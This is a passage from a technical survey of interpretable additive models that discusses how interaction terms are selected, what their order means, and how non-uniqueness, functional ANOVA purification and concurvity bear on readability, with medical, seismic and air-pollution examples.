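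In the artificial test, only six of the 100 covariates affected the outcome. GAMI-Net kept six curves and two heat maps, which matches the true function, while an explainable boosting machine with 20 pairs had 120 terms. The reduction was smaller on real data. For a bank's marketing data with 16 covariates, GAMI-Net kept 11 curves and eight heat maps. For the bicycle data with 12 covariates, it kept nine curves and 20 heat maps, the maximum that Yang and colleagues had set in advance.

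### Selecting pairs while the model trains

Giving every pair its own network soon becomes impractical. A neural additive model with 500 covariates and all their pairs would need 125,250 networks, with 850 million weights in total. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto and colleagues reduce this to 7.5 million weights by fixing the numbers of curves and heat maps in advance at 500 each. The model selects the covariates for each graph during training.

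At the start, the input to each curve is a weighted average of all the covariates, and each heat map has two such averages, one per side. The weights are

$$v = \text{entmax}(\pi / \tau),$$

where $\pi$ is a list of trainable numbers, one per covariate. Entmax converts them into weights that add up to 1, many of which can be exactly zero. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.01 over the first 4,000 training steps, which concentrates the weight on fewer and fewer covariates. The program then replaces each average with the covariate that has the largest weight and continues training. The finished graphs therefore have ordinary covariates on their axes.

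FAST evaluates each pair in isolation, after the curves are complete. Here the model selects curves and pairs together, so whether a term is selected can depend on what the other terms already explain. The model also has no heredity rule that would exclude an exclusive-or pair. The same approach works for neural basis models, whose heat maps share a set of functions as their curves do.

Kishimoto and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with 561 to 5,000 covariates. On pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each, a neural additive model with 50 curves and 50 heat maps classified 86.3 per cent correctly, and one with 500 of each classified 89.5 per cent correctly. They suggest using as many curves and heat maps as the computer allows when accuracy is the priority. But nobody is likely to read a thousand graphs, and a heat map of two pixels would mean little even on its own. They say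 the method's advantages fade below 100 covariates, so it helps most with models that are already hard to read as a whole.

### One covariate on several graphs

With single curves, a physician could state the effect of a fall in blood pressure on the odds without knowing anything else about the patient. Pairs take this away. If a covariate $x_j$ appears in $m$ pairs, its effect is spread over $m + 1$ graphs. Changing it from $a$ to $b$ changes the score by

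$$f_j(b) - f_j(a) + \sum_{k} \left[f_{jk}(b, x_k) - f_{jk}(a, x_k)\right],$$

where $k$ runs over the $m$ covariates paired with $x_j$. The reader has to know the values of all of them. With ten covariates and all 45 pairs, each covariate appears on ten graphs, namely its own curve and nine heat maps, and its effect depends on the other nine covariates. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns that adding pairs can also change a covariate's own contribution.

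Selecting only a few pairs keeps the number of graphs per covariate low. Each pair involves two covariates, so a model with $d$ curves and $q$ pairs has an average of $1 + 2q/d$ graphs per covariate. Three pairs among ten covariates give an average of 1.6. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, with ten pairs among 46 covariates, has an average of 1.4, but the pairs are spread unevenly. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is in at least three of the ten heat maps. In GAMI-Net's bicycle model the average is 4.1, even though three of the 12 covariates have no curve.

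Hsiao and colleagues found both benefits and drawbacks to including pairs in a model of the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. They predicted where the ground would spread sideways from five covariates: groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river. The model included all ten pairs, so each covariate appeared on five graphs. On the heat map for groundwater and shaking, they noticed a score of −0.7 where shaking was strong and groundwater shallow, although physically that combination should make spreading more likely. Only 35 training sites had this combination, and the ground had spread at just two of them.

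The heat map helped them find the flaw, but to repair it they had to replace the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river, and change parts of the three heat maps that link these covariates. In the map for groundwater and shaking, they replaced about 12 per cent of the 900 cells. Accuracy on the test data fell from 80 to 75 per cent. The most influential term in the original model was the heat map for elevation and shaking. Although they could draw this term in full, they left it unchanged because they had no clear physical account of elevation's role. They suspect that elevation stands in for soil conditions or closeness to rivers.

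### Two hospital models

Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56 terms (46 curves and ten heat maps). Their work revisits a mid-1990s project to identify patients who could safely be treated outside hospital. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the project's researchers considered them too risky and chose logistic regression. A separate system of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, so the networks had presumably learned it too. The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried about other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

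The additive model learned the same pattern, and its asthma graph shows it. An analyst can set the graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the score.

The other curves revealed problems that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the data turned out to contain no heart rates in that range. Apparently someone had entered all normal rates as zero.

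All these discoveries came from single curves. The ten heat maps also improved accuracy only slightly. With them, the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor 85.8 per cent of the time, up from 85.4 per cent without them. For a model with fewer than 100 terms, Caruana and colleagues would show doctors every graph in a scrollable list, along with details such as how many patients have each value.

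That is not feasible for their other model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, consisting of one curve for each of its 3,956 covariates and heat maps for 500 of the 7.8 million possible pairs. To make the model readable, Caruana and colleagues look at one patient at a time. Each term then contributes a single number, so the computer can sort the terms from those that raise the patient's risk most to those that lower it most. They report that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a given patient.

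One patient had a predicted 93 per cent chance of returning. The largest contributions came from 40 inpatient visits in total, which added 0.31 to the score, and 19 in the past year, which added 0.30. Visits in the past six and three months came next, followed by large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. Another patient had almost the same probability, but the six largest contributions all came from medicines, which together pointed to aggressive chemotherapy.

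Six terms explain only part of such a prediction. The average readmission rate of 8.9 per cent corresponds to a score of −2.32, and the first patient scored 2.63. The six largest terms account for 1.49 of this 4.95 difference, and the rest of the model accounts for more than two-thirds. All 18 graphs that Caruana and colleagues print for three patients are curves, so their example also provides no evidence that doctors can use heat maps in such a list.

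Sorting makes individual predictions easier to follow, but it does not give a reader what Räz calls functional interpretability, an understanding of how the whole function behaves. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that experts cannot examine every term carefully when there are so many. Sorting could even hide another problem like the asthma one, because a term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk appears near the bottom of the list, so a doctor who reads only the largest risk factors would miss it.

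## The view that larger interactions are acceptable if there are few of them

Some researchers care more about sparsity than about a fixed cap on the number of covariates per term. They allow terms with three or more covariates if the model has few of them, because a cap of two does not keep a model short. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model stays within that cap but has 4,456 terms, whereas a model with four curves and one three-covariate term exceeds it but has only five terms.

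A cap on order can even make a model longer and more misleading. Suppose patients recover only if they meet three conditions, and an eighth of the patients fall into each of the eight possible combinations. A single term of order 3 expresses this rule exactly, with a 1 in one cell and a 0 in the other seven. The best model of order 2 on the probability scale needs three curves and three heat maps, and it gets every group wrong:

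| Conditions met | Patients who recover | Prediction of the best order-2 model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.5% |
| One | 0% | −12.5% |
| Two | 0% | 12.5% |
| Three | 100% | 87.5% |

The order-2 model accounts for six-sevenths of the variance, so it would do well in most tests. But someone who read its six graphs correctly would conclude that patients who meet one condition do worse than those who meet none.

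Counting terms is not enough either, since a deep network is an additive model with one unreadable term. In *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models*, Enouen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) estimate that the number of samples a term needs grows exponentially with its order. They still object that most algorithms in their field either rule out interactions or let all the causes of a variable interact at once. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that guaranteed explanations are easy to compute when interactions are sparse and overlap little, but that a low order alone does not make them so.

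The practical difficulty is finding the few large interactions that matter, since thirty covariates allow 142,506 combinations of five alone.

### Selecting interactions from a trained network

An ordinary neural network can use any combination of covariates, so one approach is to train such a network and look for the combinations it relies on. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, call their version of this method SIAN. They define the strength of a combination $I$ of covariates as

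$$\omega(I) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^{|I|} f(x)}{\partial x_{i_1} \cdots \partial x_{i_{|I|}}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $f$ is the trained network's function. For a single covariate, the derivative is the slope. For a pair, it is the rate at which the slope in one covariate changes as the other covariate changes, which is zero everywhere if the function is a sum of two curves. Enouen and Liu's networks consist of flat pieces, for which such derivatives reveal little. In practice they estimate the strengths with Archipelago, a method that needs only the network's outputs.

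The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the covariates.
2. Measure the strength of each single covariate on held-out data, and keep those above a threshold.
3. Consider a pair only if enough of its smaller combinations passed (half of them, in the experiments). Measure the strength of each such pair and keep those above the threshold.
4. Continue in the same way with triples and larger combinations, up to a maximum order.
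5. Give each surviving combination its own small network, and train all of these together from scratch as an additive model.

Step 3 is a heredity rule like GAMI-Net's, and it means the program doesn't have to measure most of the large combinations. But it does not exclude exclusive-or. The formula for exclusive-or is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, and its slope in $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$. The slope is 1 for patients without drug B and −1 for patients with it. These values average zero, which is why the curve is flat, but their squares average 1. Both drugs therefore pass step 2, and the program then considers the pair.

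For the bicycle data, the strongest combinations were the hour, the hour with the working day, the working day, and the temperature. Two graphs, a heat map of hour and working day and a curve for temperature, explained 84 per cent of the variance. GAMI-Net's model of the same data had 29 graphs. With pairs included, the refitted model's error was about a third of the first network's.

The selection still depends on what the first network learned and on a threshold, which Enouen and Liu choose by testing several values on held-out data. The maximum order that gave the most accurate model ranged from one to five across their datasets.

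### Penalising order during training

Another approach is to discourage large interactions while the network is learning. *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (Tsang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) first showed that ordinary networks mix unrelated interactions. The networks were trained on the function $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, with the usual penalties on the weights. Units in the first hidden layer mostly kept the two products separate. In the second layer, nearly every unit that responded to either product depended on all four covariates, so an analyst could not find the two interactions in separate parts of the network.

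Their own design has a shared first layer, above which the network splits into separate blocks. The output is the sum of the blocks. Each block has one gate per covariate, which is close to 1 if the block uses the covariate and close to 0 otherwise, so adding up block $i$'s gates gives its order, $k_i$. Training minimises the prediction error plus the penalty

$$\max\left(\max_i k_i - K,\; 0\right) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{\tilde B}\sum_i k_i,$$

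where $K$ is the highest order the analyst will accept, $\tilde B$ is the number of blocks in use, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part.

Suppose $K$ is 3, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and three blocks use four, two and one covariates. The first part of the penalty is 1, because the largest block is one covariate over the limit. The average order is 2.33, which multiplied by $\lambda$ adds 0.23, so the total is 1.23. If the largest block drops a covariate, the first part becomes 0 and the total falls to 0.2. Once all the blocks are within the limit and their orders have stopped changing, the program fixes the gates, removes the penalty and retrains the remaining weights.

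The penalty controls the order of the terms much more directly than their number. In the example, shutting down the block with one covariate would raise the average order from 2 to 2.5 and so increase the penalty. The number of blocks, which Tsang and colleagues set to 20, is the firm limit on the number of terms.

They also used this method to predict whether patients would return to intensive care within 30 days. With 40 covariates and $K = 2$, one fitted model was almost as accurate as an ordinary network and had six curves and four heat maps, few enough for a doctor to look through. One heat map showed the chance of readmission falling as a score for the risk of death rose, and Tsang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in the data. They also trained additive models with up to 20 covariates per term to tell pictures of cats from pictures of deer, but nobody can draw a function of 20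 covariates. Tsang and colleagues warn that training may not find the correct interactions, and that trying several values of $K$ is slow.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, propose a similar penalty without a fixed maximum. In their thought experiment, a decision tree can split patients using functions of several covariates. Each non-linear interaction term is penalised in proportion to its order, so the tree uses a large term only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. They expect such a tree to be extremely slow to train because the number of possible functions grows exponentially.

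Their rule implies that a term's difficulty is proportional to its number of covariates. At one unit per covariate, a triple counts as three units and three pairs count as six, so the triple is rated easier to read. If difficulty were instead proportional to the number of cells, with ten levels per covariate, the triple would count as 1,000 units and the three pairs as only 300. Counting covariates suits the example of the three conditions, in which the triple is one simple statement, while counting cells suits a triple whose cells all differ.

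### Pruning a network until groups appear

Friedman and Stuetzle (1981) had proposed a much more flexible kind of sum, called projection pursuit. Each function in it takes a weighted mix of covariates:

$$f_1(\beta_1^\top x) + \dots + f_r(\beta_r^\top x),$$

where $\beta_j^\top x$ stands for a sum such as 0.6 × age + 0.3 × temperature − 0.7 × blood pressure. An analyst can draw each function as a single curve, but the horizontal axis is the mix, and the order of the term is the number of covariates with nonzero weights. The effect of an extra year of age depends on where the patient lies on the curve, and so on all the other covariates in the mix.

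Interactions are also hard to recognise in this form. For example,

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

so two parabolas can represent a product. Each is easy to draw, but neither reveals on its own that the covariates multiply each other. The restriction to one covariate per curve is therefore what makes the curves of an ordinary additive model useful.

A neural network with one hidden layer is a version of projection pursuit in which every curve has the same basic shape. Allerbo and Jörnsten (2020), in *Flexible, Non-Parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks*, turn such a network into a readable additive model by removing most of its links. If a hidden node's only remaining links are to age and temperature, it is a function of those two covariates. Nodes linked to the same covariates together form one term, and adding nodes to the group lets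 that term take a more complicated shape.

Their method, PrAda-net, trains the network in three stages. The first has no penalty. The second adds the adaptive lasso, which charges each weight $\theta_j$ according to its value $\hat\theta_j$ at the end of the first stage:

$$\lambda \sum_j \frac{|\theta_j|}{|\hat\theta_j|^2}.$$

A weight that was 2 now has a penalty of $\lambda/4$ per unit, while a weight that was 0.1 has a penalty of $100\lambda$, which is 400 times as large. Important links therefore stay almost unchanged and weak ones shrink towards zero. The ordinary lasso penalizes every weight at the same rate, so it shrinks important links along with the rest. The third stage updates the penalties and uses a training method that sets a weight to exactly zero when a step would otherwise push it past zero.

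Allerbo and Jörnsten tested this on data they generated from four curves, with a fifth covariate that had no effect. PrAda-net found all four curves in all 50 runs, but included a false term of two covariates in a few. An ordinary lasso network with the same number of weights included a false term of four covariates in 82 per cent of runs. PrAda-net works best with a single hidden layer. Deeper networks became more compact, but in preliminary tests they were much harder to interpret.

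### Three models of British air pollution

From 1961 to 2005, a network of British monitoring stations took daily measurements of black smoke, which comes mostly from burning coal and diesel. *Generalized Additive Models for Gigadata* (Wood, Li and colleagues, 2017) fits an additive model to about 9.5 million of these measurements. Its eleven covariates are the year, the day of the year, the day of the week, the station's east and north coordinates, its height, rainfall, the day's minimum and maximum temperatures, and the mean temperatures one and two days earlier. The model predicts the logarithm of the smoke concentration, so each term multiplies the concentration by a factor.

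Wood and colleagues chose the terms by hand. They first studied place and time separately. Time entered on three scales: the year for the long-term trend, the day of the year for the seasons, and the day of the week for the working week. They let each pair of these scales interact, and then let the map of pollution vary with each scale. The remaining errors depended strongly on temperature, so they added an interaction between the minimum and maximum temperatures. The errors were still somewhat correlated with the previous days' temperatures, so they added an interacting pair for those too.

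Allerbo and Jörnsten gave PrAda-net the same covariates and a hidden layer of 100 nodes, without any of this preliminary work. They fitted it to 20 random splits of the data and reported the model whose set of terms was most similar to those of the other 19. They did the same with an ordinary lasso.

| Order | Hand-built model | PrAda-net | Ordinary lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year; day of year; weekday; height; rainfall | all covariates except the previous day's temperature | weekday; east; north; height |
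| 2 | year and day of year; year and weekday; day of year and weekday; east and north; minimum and maximum temperature; temperatures of the two previous days | day of year and maximum temperature; east and north; east and height; north and height | day of year and temperature two days earlier; east and north; rainfall and height; north and height |
| 3 | east and north with year; with day of year; with weekday | minimum, maximum and previous day's temperature; east, north and height | year, rainfall and east; year, east and north |
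| 4 | none | none | five terms |
| 5 | none | none | one term |
| 6 | none | none | two terms |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 18 |

All three models also have a constant for each type of site, an adjustment for each station, and a correction for the correlation between successive days. Each explains about 79 per cent of the variance. The models have similar numbers of terms because Allerbo and Jörnsten tuned the penalties to match the hand-built model, so the similarity is not evidence that about 15 terms is the right number. The models differ mainly in the order of their interactions. One of the lasso's terms combines six covariates (the year, the day of the year, both of the day's temperatures, rainfall and height), which is too many to plot.

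PrAda-net's selection was also more stable. Its 20 models contained 52 different terms in total, of which six had more than three covariates. The lasso's 20 models contained 143 different terms, of which 103 had more than three covariates. Allerbo and Jörnsten measured the similarity of two models by dividing the number of terms in both by the number in either. The typical PrAda-net model had an average similarity of 0.63 to the others, and the typical lasso model had 0.18. Two models of 16 terms each with a similarity of 0.63 would share about 12 terms, while two models of 18 terms each with a similarity of 0.18 would share about five or six.

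The equal accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. Wood and colleagues' model explains 79 per cent of the variance with the correction for successive days, but 70 per cent without it. Removing all the weather covariates lowered the share explained by only about two percentage points, so models can differ in important ways while explaining nearly the same share of the variance.

One such difference is how the models treat the year. In PrAda-net's typical model, the year appears only in its own curve, so apart from the effects of weather, pollution changes by the same factor everywhere between 1962 and 1972. The hand-built model lets each place have its own trend. In Wood and colleagues' maps, days above the current European limit disappear quickly from London after the Clean Air Acts but persist much longer in the industrial cities of the north. A historian of air pollution would learn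 more from the hand-built model, even though it explains no more of the variance.

### Why a map that changes by year is readable

The term for east, north and year has three covariates, so a limit of two per term would exclude it. Yet Wood and colleagues can use a row of maps for several years, or an animation of the whole period, to show how pollution changed. Readers can follow these because two of the three covariates describe one familiar thing, a place. The smoother also treats all directions on the map alike, so readers don't have to interpret the east and north coordinates separately.

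The third covariate has a natural order, and the map changes gradually along it, so maps for a few years are enough to suggest the rest. If the map changed abruptly and with no trend from year to year, the reader would need all 45 maps. The day of the week has no such trend, but it has only seven values.

An analyst can also cut the lasso's term for year, rainfall and east into yearly heat maps, with rainfall along one side and distance east along the other. But distance east doesn't identify a place. Birmingham has almost the same value as Berwick-upon-Tweed, which is more than 300 kilometres further north. PrAda-net's term for east, north and height has a different problem, which is that each place has only one height. A map for 200 metres would have data only where the ground is at that height, and would rely on guesswork elsewhere.

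Seet and colleagues' rule does not capture these differences. At one unit per covariate in each interaction, the hand-built model totals 21 units, PrAda-net's 14 and the lasso's 51. The rule correctly ranks the lasso's model last, but it ranks PrAda-net's ahead of the hand-built one, whose triples are easier to read.

Even a triple that contains a map can be hard to explain. In Enouen and Liu's model of Californian house prices, one term combines latitude, longitude and the population of the local census block. They draw it as small maps of three regions, each with a low and a high population. A high population goes with higher prices on the rural northern coast, while Los Angeles and San Francisco follow a different pattern. The maps show this clearly, but to understand it a reader needs to know that cities have more, smaller census blocks, so a block's population is a poor guide to how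 crowded the area is.

A three-way interaction, like the heat map of age and cancer, is easy to misread by itself. The hand-built model's term for place and year contains only departures from the average map and the national trend. Wood and colleagues' maps show the model's full predictions, which are what most readers want to see.

### Sharing functions saves parameters but not graphs

A model with many terms can still be cheap to store and train. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, compute the shared functions $h_1, \dots, h_B$ of their neural basis models with a single network. The curve for covariate $i$ is then

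$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{ik}\,h_k(x_i).$$

With $B = 100$, the shared network has about 63,000 weights, and each covariate adds 101 more parameters, compared with about 6,400 in a neural additive model. The two models are about the same size with ten covariates, but the shared version is much smaller with hundreds.

Pairs work in the same way, with a second set of shared functions that take two inputs. For a credit dataset with 39 covariates, this reduced the number of parameters in a model with all the pairs from 5.3 million to 0.3 million, but both models have 39 curves and 741 heat maps. Two curves built from the same shared functions can have completely different shapes, so a reader who has studied one still has to study the other.

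Radenovic and colleagues also trained a model with triples on a forest dataset with 54 covariates, and the triples raised the accuracy from 89 to 96 per cent. They argue that triples are very hard to visualise and therefore not interpretable. The air-pollution maps are a counterexample to the general claim. But the forest model would be unreadable even if all its triples were as clear as those maps, because 54 covariates allow 24,804 triples and Radenovic and colleagues do not select terms.

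### Keeping every order and reading only the low ones

The methods so far leave out most of the large interactions. An analyst can instead keep them, read only the curves and heat maps, and report how much the rest contributes. *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (Watanabe, Kuramata and colleagues, 2021) does this with a single extra term. The method first fits the curves and pairs, forcing some to rise or fall steadily where that is common sense, and removes the weakest. It then trains an ordinary boosted-tree model on the remaining errors, using all the covariates, and adds it to the sum. Because this unreadable term is fitted last, it cannot change the graphs.

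Watanabe and colleagues measure a term's effect by how far its output typically departs from its average. The term's importance is its effect divided by the total effect of all the terms. If the curves and pairs have a total effect of 9 and the unreadable term has an effect of 1, its importance is 10 per cent. They propose using the unreadable term's importance to measure how far readers can trust an interpretation based on the graphs. It was small in both datasets, and adding the unreadable term reduced the error by about 2 per cent for Californian house prices and by less than 1 per cent for a survey of café customers.

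The figure is an average, though, so readers can learn little from it about any one prediction. A term with a small average effect can still have a large effect for a few unusual patients and reverse the decision about them. For a single prediction, it would be more useful to report the unreadable term's actual contribution next to those of the curves and pairs.

Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011) fit all orders of interaction at once in *Additive Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process predicts an outcome from the outcomes of similar cases, and the analyst specifies what counts as similar. Duvenaud and colleagues compare two cases on each covariate separately and combine the results. Suppose the similarities on three covariates are 1, 0.5 and 0. The first-order similarity is their sum, 1.5. The second-order similarity is the sum of the products of each pair, 0.5. The third-order similarity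 is the product of all three, 0. Two cases that differ completely on one covariate can therefore still help predict each other's outcomes through the lower orders.

The model multiplies each order's similarity by a variance that it learns from the data. With ten covariates, the model needs only ten variances, and an algebraic shortcut avoids computing every term separately. Duvenaud and colleagues interpret the variances as the share of the function that comes from each order. The table gives these shares for six of their datasets, as rounded percentages.

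| Dataset | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Higher orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 71 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| Servo motor | 59 | 27 | 0 | 14 |
| Heart disease | 78 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| House prices | 0 | 1 | 81 | 19 |
| Liver disorders | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Duvenaud and colleagues recommend plotting the low-order functions when they account for most of the variance. By this measure, curves and heat maps would cover 84 per cent of the concrete model but almost none of the diabetes model, in which the sixth order alone accounts for 96 per cent.

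That does not mean the diabetes data require interactions between six covariates. A Gaussian process restricted to single curves misclassified 22.4 per cent of the diabetes cases, compared with 23.1 per cent for the model with all orders. The two models were also about equally accurate on the liver data. A function of six covariates can be almost constant in five of them, which makes it practically a curve, but the model still counts its variance under order six. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions even if one represents an effect as a readable curve and the other includes it in a large interaction.

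## The view that a short sum can still mislead, because its terms are not unique

The two models of the diabetes data predict almost equally well but differ in order. More generally, two additive models can make the same predictions and still contain different curves. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for restraint in describing such models as interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. Limiting the number or order of the terms does not answer this objection, because their examples have only two or three curves. Even a reader who reads the graphs correctly and remembers to apply the link function can form a false belief about the data.

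A short sum can still mislead because effects can move from one term to another without changing any prediction, because correlated covariates can replace one another, or because the data support many models about equally well. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each problem, but some achieve much more than others.

### Moving effects between terms

The simplest moves are harmless. If an analyst adds 5 to the whole age curve and subtracts 5 from the whole temperature curve, no prediction changes, and centring each curve at zero rules this out. Interaction terms allow much larger moves. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example

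$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 \;=\; -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2).$$

Both sides are the same function, but the curve for $x_1$ rises on the left and falls on the right.

The model of age and cancer discussed earlier can be rewritten in the same way, by moving part of the age effect into the heat map:

| | Age 40 | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age curve, original | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Age curve, rewritten | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
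| Interaction term without cancer, original | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Interaction term without cancer, rewritten | −2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Interaction term with cancer, original | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Interaction term with cancer, rewritten | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

Every patient has the same score as before, but the age curve now falls with age.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* shows that ordinary software produces models like this. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, where each tree could use two covariates, the heat map for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. In similar models of defendants' risk of reoffending, many of the single-covariate terms had the opposite sign from those in models fitted by other methods. The fitting procedure did not favour curves over heat maps, so it divided the effects between them haphazardly.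 Explainable boosting machines fit the curves first, which prevents most of this. Even so, in one such model of deaths in intensive care, the heat maps contained a noticeable part of the effect of blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many pairs.

### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The usual remedy is a rule that picks out one version of the model. The functional ANOVA decomposition, named after the analysis of variance, allows an interaction term to contain only what lower-order terms cannot express. If the covariates are independent, the terms are

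$$f_\emptyset = \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

$$f_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_j] - f_\emptyset,$$

$$f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_j,x_k] - f_j(x_j) - f_k(x_k) - f_\emptyset.$$

The constant is the average score. The age curve at 80 is the average score of patients aged 80, minus the overall average. The interaction term for age and cancer is whatever remains of the average for 80-year-olds with cancer after subtracting the constant and both single terms. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state the general formula for a set $S$ of covariates:

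$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\; \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_T].$$

Each of these terms averages to zero over any one of its covariates, with the others held at any fixed values. The terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole function.

An analyst does not have to fit the model again to obtain this version. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* gives an algorithm for any model whose terms are tables of numbers, which includes all models made of trees:

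1. Start with the terms of the highest order. For a heat map, calculate the average of each row, weighting every cell by the share of patients in it.
2. Subtract this average from the row, and add it to the curve of the covariate that labels the rows.
3. Do the same for the columns, and repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Continue with the next lower order. At the end, move the average of each curve into the constant.

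In the rewritten model of age and cancer, six patients in seven have no cancer, so the interaction term at age 40 averages (6 × −2.1 − 1.4)/7 = −2. Moving this average to the age curve lowers the curve from 1.2 to −0.8, its original height. The same step at age 80 raises the curve from −0.8 to 1.2. If the three ages are equally common, one pass restores the original terms, except that 0.2 moves from the age curve to the constant. In tests on random tables, the first pass made almost all of the correction.

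Purification can also change what researchers conclude from an experiment. An earlier study of random forests simulated pairs of genes with supposedly different kinds of interaction, including "synergistic" and "redundant" ones, and its results suggested that the forests learned interactions poorly. After purification, the four simulations with an interaction turned out to have equally strong ones. The simulations differed mainly in the genes' separate effects, which were up to three times as large in some as in others. The forests had found the interactions more easily when the separate effects were strong.

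### One rule, three distributions

The decomposition is unique only for a given distribution of the covariates. Suppose again that patients recover only if they take both of two drugs. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for the others, and suppose that each patient takes each drug with probability $p$, independently of the other. Recovery is the product $AB$, and its decomposition is

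$$AB = p^2 + p(A-p) + p(B-p) + (A-p)(B-p).$$

Each single term has variance $p^3(1-p)$, and the interaction term has variance $p^2(1-p)^2$. The single terms therefore make up $2p/(1+p)$ of the total variance.

| | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| Rise in drug A's own term when a patient takes it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Variance due to the single terms | 18% | 67% | 95% |
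| Variance due to the interaction | 82% | 33% | 5% |

The drugs work in the same way in all three columns. But an analyst who drops interactions that account for less than a tenth of the variance would keep the interaction between the drugs in the first two columns and drop it in the third. The resulting model of order 1 would fit very well on average, but it would predict a recovery probability of −81 per cent for the 1 per cent of patients who take neither drug.

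If either drug alone is enough for recovery, the pattern reverses. The single terms then account for 95 per cent of the variance when both drugs are rare and 18 per cent when both are common. A function's apparent order therefore depends partly on the patient population. Ferrere and colleagues report that terms of order one and two often captured most of the variance in the models they examined, but the two-drug example suggests that this may not hold in another population.

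Analysts therefore need to state which distribution they used. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* recommends the true distribution of the data, which analysts usually have to estimate. In the reoffending models, the choice of estimate changed the size of some effects and occasionally their sign. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the observed data. *SCAN* (2026), a method for neural additive models with high-order terms, also purifies the terms after training, but treats the covariates as independent. This makes the calculation easier but gives weight to combinations that never occur, which in the Californian data would include pairs of latitude and longitude that lie in the sea.

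For correlated covariates, Ferrere and colleagues use a weaker condition, that each term be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its covariates. The decomposition is then unique if every combination of values within the covariates' ranges has a probability density above some positive minimum. This guarantee does not cover a term like PrAda-net's for east, north and height, because each place has only one height.

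Park and colleagues build the rule into the network. Their basic unit for one covariate is an S-shaped step from 1 down to a negative constant, and they choose the constant so that the unit averages zero. For example, if a quarter of the patients lie beyond a sharp step, the constant is −3. An interaction term is a sum of products of such units, so it averages zero over each of its covariates throughout training.

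They then measured how much each model's terms changed when the training data and starting weights varied, with lower scores meaning more stable terms. Among models with pairs, their method averaged 0.042 across nine datasets, compared with 0.079 for neural additive models and 0.069 for neural basis models. They also ranked the terms by estimated importance on three artificial functions. Their method ranked a true term above a false one at least 94 per cent of the time. Neural additive models did so less than 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than a random order.

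### Concurvity

A rule about interactions is little help when the covariates nearly duplicate one another. Concurvity is the case where a sum of functions of some covariates closely imitates a function of another:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \ne i} h_j(x_j).$$

If $h_i(x_i)$ nearly equals the sum of the functions $h_j(x_j)$ of the other covariates, an analyst can add any multiple of $h_i$ to the curve for $x_i$ and subtract the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the other curves, and the predictions will hardly change. This can happen without interaction terms, so the problem affects even models that satisfy the strictest view.

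*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with NeuralProphet, a forecasting program that can add a daily pattern to a weekly one. Any pattern that repeats every day also repeats every week, so a daily effect could belong to either. By default, the program builds the daily pattern from six waves and the weekly one from three. These cannot overlap, because the weekly pattern would need a seventh wave to include a one-day cycle. When Siems and colleagues allowed 400 waves for each, the forecasts fitted the data much better, but both patterns filled with rapid oscillations that cancelled each other out.

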